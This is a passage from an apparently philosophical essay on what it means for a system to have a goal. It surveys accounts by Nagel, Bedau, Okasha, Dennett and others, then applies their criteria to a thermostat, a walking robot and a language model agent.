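One reply is to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances. If the door had opened, the dog would have left. This also covers a thermostat whose furnace is too small for a cold spell, since the room would have stayed at 65°F on a milder day. But Tugby, drawing on an objection by Lowell Nissen, describes a case where this test gives the wrong answer. Suppose it is bitterly cold outside the cave, and when the door opens, the dog feels the cold and decides to stay in. The test then implies that the dog was never trying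 to get out, even though it was.

We could add "provided that the dog's goal doesn't change", but then the definition of a goal would contain the word "goal". Adding "in ideal conditions" has a similar fault, because we would need to know the dog's goal to say which conditions were ideal. Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would have left, and suspects the answer is the dog's goal. This worry is less serious for a thermostat. Its wiring and the size of its furnace make it true that the room would have stayed warm on a milder day, and we can describe both without mentioning goals.

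Another reply is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. The thermostat's dial still points to 65 when the room is at 50. Critics answer that the dial represents a temperature only to the people who read it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, is more sympathetic to representations, though not specifically to the thermostat's. Cognitive scientists routinely ascribe representations to parts of organisms that have no conscious thoughts, and a system can produce goal-directed behaviour by comparing a representation of the goal with the present state and acting on the difference. Okasha considers this the most promising basis for treating goals as objective, but isn't sure it covers every biological process people call goal-directed.

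If having a goal requires representing the target, two controllers that regulate equally well can differ in whether they have a goal. A thermostat with a dial has a separate part that represents the target. The trained regulator u = −0.618x holds the error at zero because its action is zero there, and it has no part that represents the target or could be set to a different one.

### Behaviour that fits several goals

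Even successful behaviour usually fits more than one goal. Tugby gives the example of a baby that cries at night while its parents sleep through it. The baby might have wanted milk, a cuddle or a game, and we can't tell which from the crying alone.

Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over a day. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that experiments with artificial light could show that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, even though they benefit from something else that varies with light. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. In either case, artificial light separates the light from whatever normally goes with it, just as moving the coin in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level.

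No series of experiments can rule out every rival goal, however, because any goal can be made more specific. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go to the cheese if it could only eat it later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. An experiment could distinguish any two of these goals, because they would lead to different behaviour in some situation, but there are endlessly many pairs to test. This limit isn't specific to goals. Any finite set of measurements fits many possible physical laws, but physicists can still show that most possible laws are wrong.

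### Nagel's answer to the ball in the bowl

The behavior of a marble in a bowl is plastic, because the marble reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns after a push. One could accept that the marble has a goal to a very slight degree, as Rosenblueth and Wiener apparently would have. Nagel thought this would make the idea of having a goal useless, because nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would qualify.

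Nagel therefore added a requirement of *independence*. At any moment, each variable that governs the system must be able to take any value, whatever the values of the others. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the two vary together only because they are connected.

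The marble fails this test. At a distance x from the centre of a bowl of radius R, a marble of mass m feels a restoring force of

force = −mgx/R

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Once x has a value, the force has one too. A thermostat passes. If someone cuts its wire, the room can be at 60°F with the furnace either on or off. The house with the jammed gas valve fails along with the marble, because the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures fixes the rate at which heat leaks out.

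That seems to be the right result, but Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), argued that Nagel's requirement is unclear about which variables have to be independent, and that no way of making it precise works:

| Version of the requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
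| At least two independent forces restore the system | It admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it |
| Those forces are also coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | It excludes most working regulators, which match one to the other |
| They are independent except for the match that the system itself brings about | It admits the marble, because breaking the bowl also ends the match |
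| The link between them is not simple and direct | It admits a pendulum with enough pointless machinery attached |

In the last version, Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band and swings above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the length of the rubber band depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The system is complicated, but it still has no goal.

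The fifth version is the closest to Nagel's later position, and the objection to it is weaker than the others. Cutting a thermostat's wire leaves a furnace that can still heat the room at any temperature, whereas breaking a bowl removes the restoring force. We can state this difference by requiring negative feedback, in which a sensor's reading controls a separate source of energy. Tugby notes that this requirement also excludes balls and pendulums. However, someone has to look inside the system to apply it, because observing behaviour is no longer enough.

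### Benefits and mistakes

Bedau concluded that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom does nobody any good, not because it is too simple. Suppose an animal had a marble and bowl inside its head as an organ of balance. The marble would roll as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system because its movements would help the animal. To benefit, something must have interests of its own. A plant benefits from water, but a whirlpool in a draining bath doesn't benefit from the water that keeps it going.

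Some philosophers object that benefit is a value judgement and has no place in science. Bedau replies that we can find out by observation whether water makes a plant healthier. A weapon that pursues targets nobody intended is a harder case for this view, because it may benefit no one yet seems just as goal-directed as a weapon that works properly.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that an activity is goal-directed only if it can go wrong, so their criterion is correctness rather than benefit. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen rather than to the injury itself. Collagen is a protein that becomes exposed when a blood vessel tears, and Hill and colleagues call the sequence a *marker* for the injury. The same sequence can appear on a fatty deposit inside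 an artery. The platelets then form a clot where there is no injury, and the clot may block the artery.

Animals often need markers because feedback from the goal itself comes too slowly. Food takes hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would overeat badly. A stretched stomach is one of the signals that make it stop in time.

Markers also help answer a standard objection to Nagel's account. In autoimmune disease the immune system persistently attacks the body, so the account seems to imply that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, and that it attacks the body by mistake because the body's own cells carry markers it can't tell apart from those of an infection.

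Whether the CoinRun agent likewise mistook the end of the level for a sign of the coin depends on the standard used to judge it. For the immune system, the standard is what keeps the animal alive. If the agent is judged by the reward its designers chose, running past the coin was a mistake, but the agent may have succeeded if the standard is whatever it had learned to steer by. The concept of a marker gives no basis for choosing between these standards.

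### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), explain why a system's dynamics can't provide such a standard by themselves. If a goal were just an attractor, the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die, and no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal.

They argue that a goal-directed action must be shaped by its goal from start to finish. The action must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it, though bending down to pick it up is directed at the note. The action must then adjust to disturbances and obstacles, and how it ends must depend on whether it succeeded. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale and finds none in the fridge or the pantry. The guest tries a shop, then a café that has some, and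 then stops looking for ginger ale and starts looking for a glass.

After a failure, the agent might try again with a small change, switch methods, or give up and turn to something else that serves a wider goal. A broken washing machine that repeats its cycle forever is persistent in a way, but the results don't affect what it does next.

A programmer could make a robot do much of this. Barandiaran and Rama answer that a robot that stops when its task is complete may only be following a list of steps, and that success does not matter to it. Failure likewise does not matter to a machine that only records "failed". They argue that success and failure matter to an organism because each of its actions belongs to a web of habits that support one another and sustain its whole way of life.

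That answer makes having a goal depend on self-maintenance rather than on the pattern of behaviour. Two systems could start, adjust and stop in the same ways, but only the one with a way of life to maintain would have a goal. Someone who thinks a missile has a goal will want a reason to accept this restriction. Saying that machines are indifferent doesn't provide an independent reason if "indifferent" just means that they don't maintain themselves.

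### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can work from its physics, work from what its designers built it to do, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. He saw no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and merely behaving as if one did, so he thought we should ask whether the stance helps us explain and predict the system.

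McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) expressed this idea mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The states they ascribe to a system combine belief-like and desire-like features. The proofs are in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which considers only a system's inputs and outputs. They pair the system with an imagined environment and a condition for success. The system behaves as if it were perfectly rational in pursuing that success if no other system would be more likely to achieve it at least once.

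They prove that some such pairing makes a system's behaviour the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output after the same history. A thermostat has a goal in this sense. So does a heater whose switch is stuck on, since we can pair it with an environment that rewards it for staying on. A system that chooses its actions by flipping coins does not have one, because choosing at random between two actions can't be better than always taking the better one.

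The result changes if the system has limited memory. Suppose a driver must pass the first of two identical turnings and take the second, but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Always turning fails, and so does always driving on. If the driver turns with probability p each time, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. The only optimal strategy available to the driver is therefore a random one.

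The beliefs this method ascribes are also odd, because the system acts as if it hasn't yet succeeded. Someone firing flares to alert a ship that can't reply should likewise act as if the crew hasn't seen one. If the crew has already seen one, firing more makes no difference, so the decision depends only on the case where they haven't.

So many systems are optimal for some goal that McGregor and colleagues question whether optimality can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle. Their result resembles Virgo and colleagues' theorem about good regulators, in which an observer can ascribe beliefs even to a doorstop.

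### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument from goals to agency as a whole. David Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for being an agent, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. The observer may or may not count the stick in a person's hand as part of the person.
- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether a system passes depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
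- An agent has a goal. But every possible behaviour is optimal for a reward that is always zero, so the observer needs some principle for ruling out empty goals.
- An agent adapts. A frozen policy changes its output when its input changes, but it never changes the rule that connects them. An observer can count either kind of change as adaptation.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises further problems with measuring goal-directedness. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. If two mice compete for one piece, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard suggest that researchers should simulate agents in realistic settings and watch how their behaviour develops, without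 first deciding what the agents' goals are. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear.

### How much the observer can choose

Bedau had already argued against the idea that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in it. If that were true, there would have been no goals before there were people, undiscovered animals would have no goals now, and a marble would acquire a goal as soon as someone cared where it rolled.

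Defenders of the intentional stance can answer that nobody has to take the stance, and that it only matters whether it would work if someone did. This is a good answer, but it concedes a lot to the realist, because an observer who chooses an interpretation can't choose whether its predictions come true.

Suppose someone records once a minute, for 1,000 minutes, whether a thermostat's gas valve is open. The zero reward favours neither setting, so it doesn't help compress the record, which takes 1,000 bits. If the interpretation "it keeps the room near 65°F", together with the temperature readings, predicts the valve correctly 99% of the time, the record needs only about 81 bits. Dennett regarded savings of this kind as the sign of a real pattern, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could serve as a principle for choosing a frame. Dependence on a frame doesn't make a result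 subjective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the road, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

This reply supports a weaker claim than a realist about goals might want. As Orseau and colleagues noted, a thermostat's switching rule is about as simple as its supposed goal, so the rule would compress the record just as well. The pattern is real, but we can describe it without calling it a goal. Attributing a goal to a system is more useful when it correctly predicts what the system will do in a situation where nobody has observed it.

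A wrong explanation can also give good predictions. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which takes long detours to its prey and appears to study the ground and plan its route before it sets off. Experiments have shown that it chooses each movement by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Someone who thought it was following a plan would often predict the right path but be wrong about how the spider found it. Okasha adds that people are prone from an early age to see purposes in things, which is a reason to doubt our first impression of any system that seems to pursue a goal.

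### A thermostat, a walking robot and a language model

The accounts disagree most clearly when we apply them to the same machines. The robot here is the six-legged one that Liu and colleagues trained to walk on rough ground. The language model agent is the one that moved through a grid towards a goal square and fetched a key when a locked door was in the way. Most of these philosophers never discussed such machines, so the table applies their criteria for them:

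| What a goal requires | Thermostat | Walking robot | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | yes | yes: it corrects its movements after a push | yes, while it sees the results of its moves |
| Belief and desire | no | no | disputed |
| Persistence, plasticity and independence | yes, against a few disturbances | yes, against pushes and uneven ground | yes, where it finds a way round obstacles |
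| A representation of the goal | yes, if a dial counts | unknown | the prompt contains one; the model's use of it is uncertain |
| A benefit to someone | yes: the people in the room | yes, if somebody needs it to walk | yes, if it does useful work |
| The possibility of mistakes | by its owner's standard | by its designers' standard | by its user's or developer's standard |
| Self-maintenance, with actions that start, adjust and stop for the goal | no | no | no, even if it retries or gives up |
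| Usefulness of the intentional stance | slight | moderate | high |
| A chosen frame | does it include the furnace? | does it include the training process? | does it include the prompt and tools? |

The robot clearly regulates something, but several goals fit what it does. It might be keeping itself upright, maintaining its speed or staying close to the example gaits that its training rewarded. These goals usually require the same movements. They would require different ones after a push if the robot could recover only by moving unlike any of the examples. If it moved that way, we could rule out matching the gaits as its overriding goal, but we couldn't decide between the other two.

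The language model agent is harder to classify because it can generate a description of its goal. The description by itself is weak evidence that the agent has the goal, since a model could repeat its instructions without being guided by them. The agent's tendency to pick up useless keys might have been a separate goal or just a habit.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed tests that separate goals from habits in animals, and Okasha discusses two of them. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. In the second, a different action starts to produce the food, and the rat has to learn the change. Okasha thinks the second test is too strict a requirement for having a goal, but it would still be informative about a machine.

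Researchers could adapt both tests to the language model by telling it, halfway through a trial, that the goal square had become worthless or that a different action now opened the door. A model with frozen parameters could pass, because the new information would arrive in its input. An ordinary thermostat has no input for such information, and neither does a walking policy that receives only readings from the robot's body. Passing would bring the language model closer than either of these machines to what Taylor means by belief and desire. It would not satisfy Barandiaran and Rama, because the model would still have no way of life that failure could put at risk.
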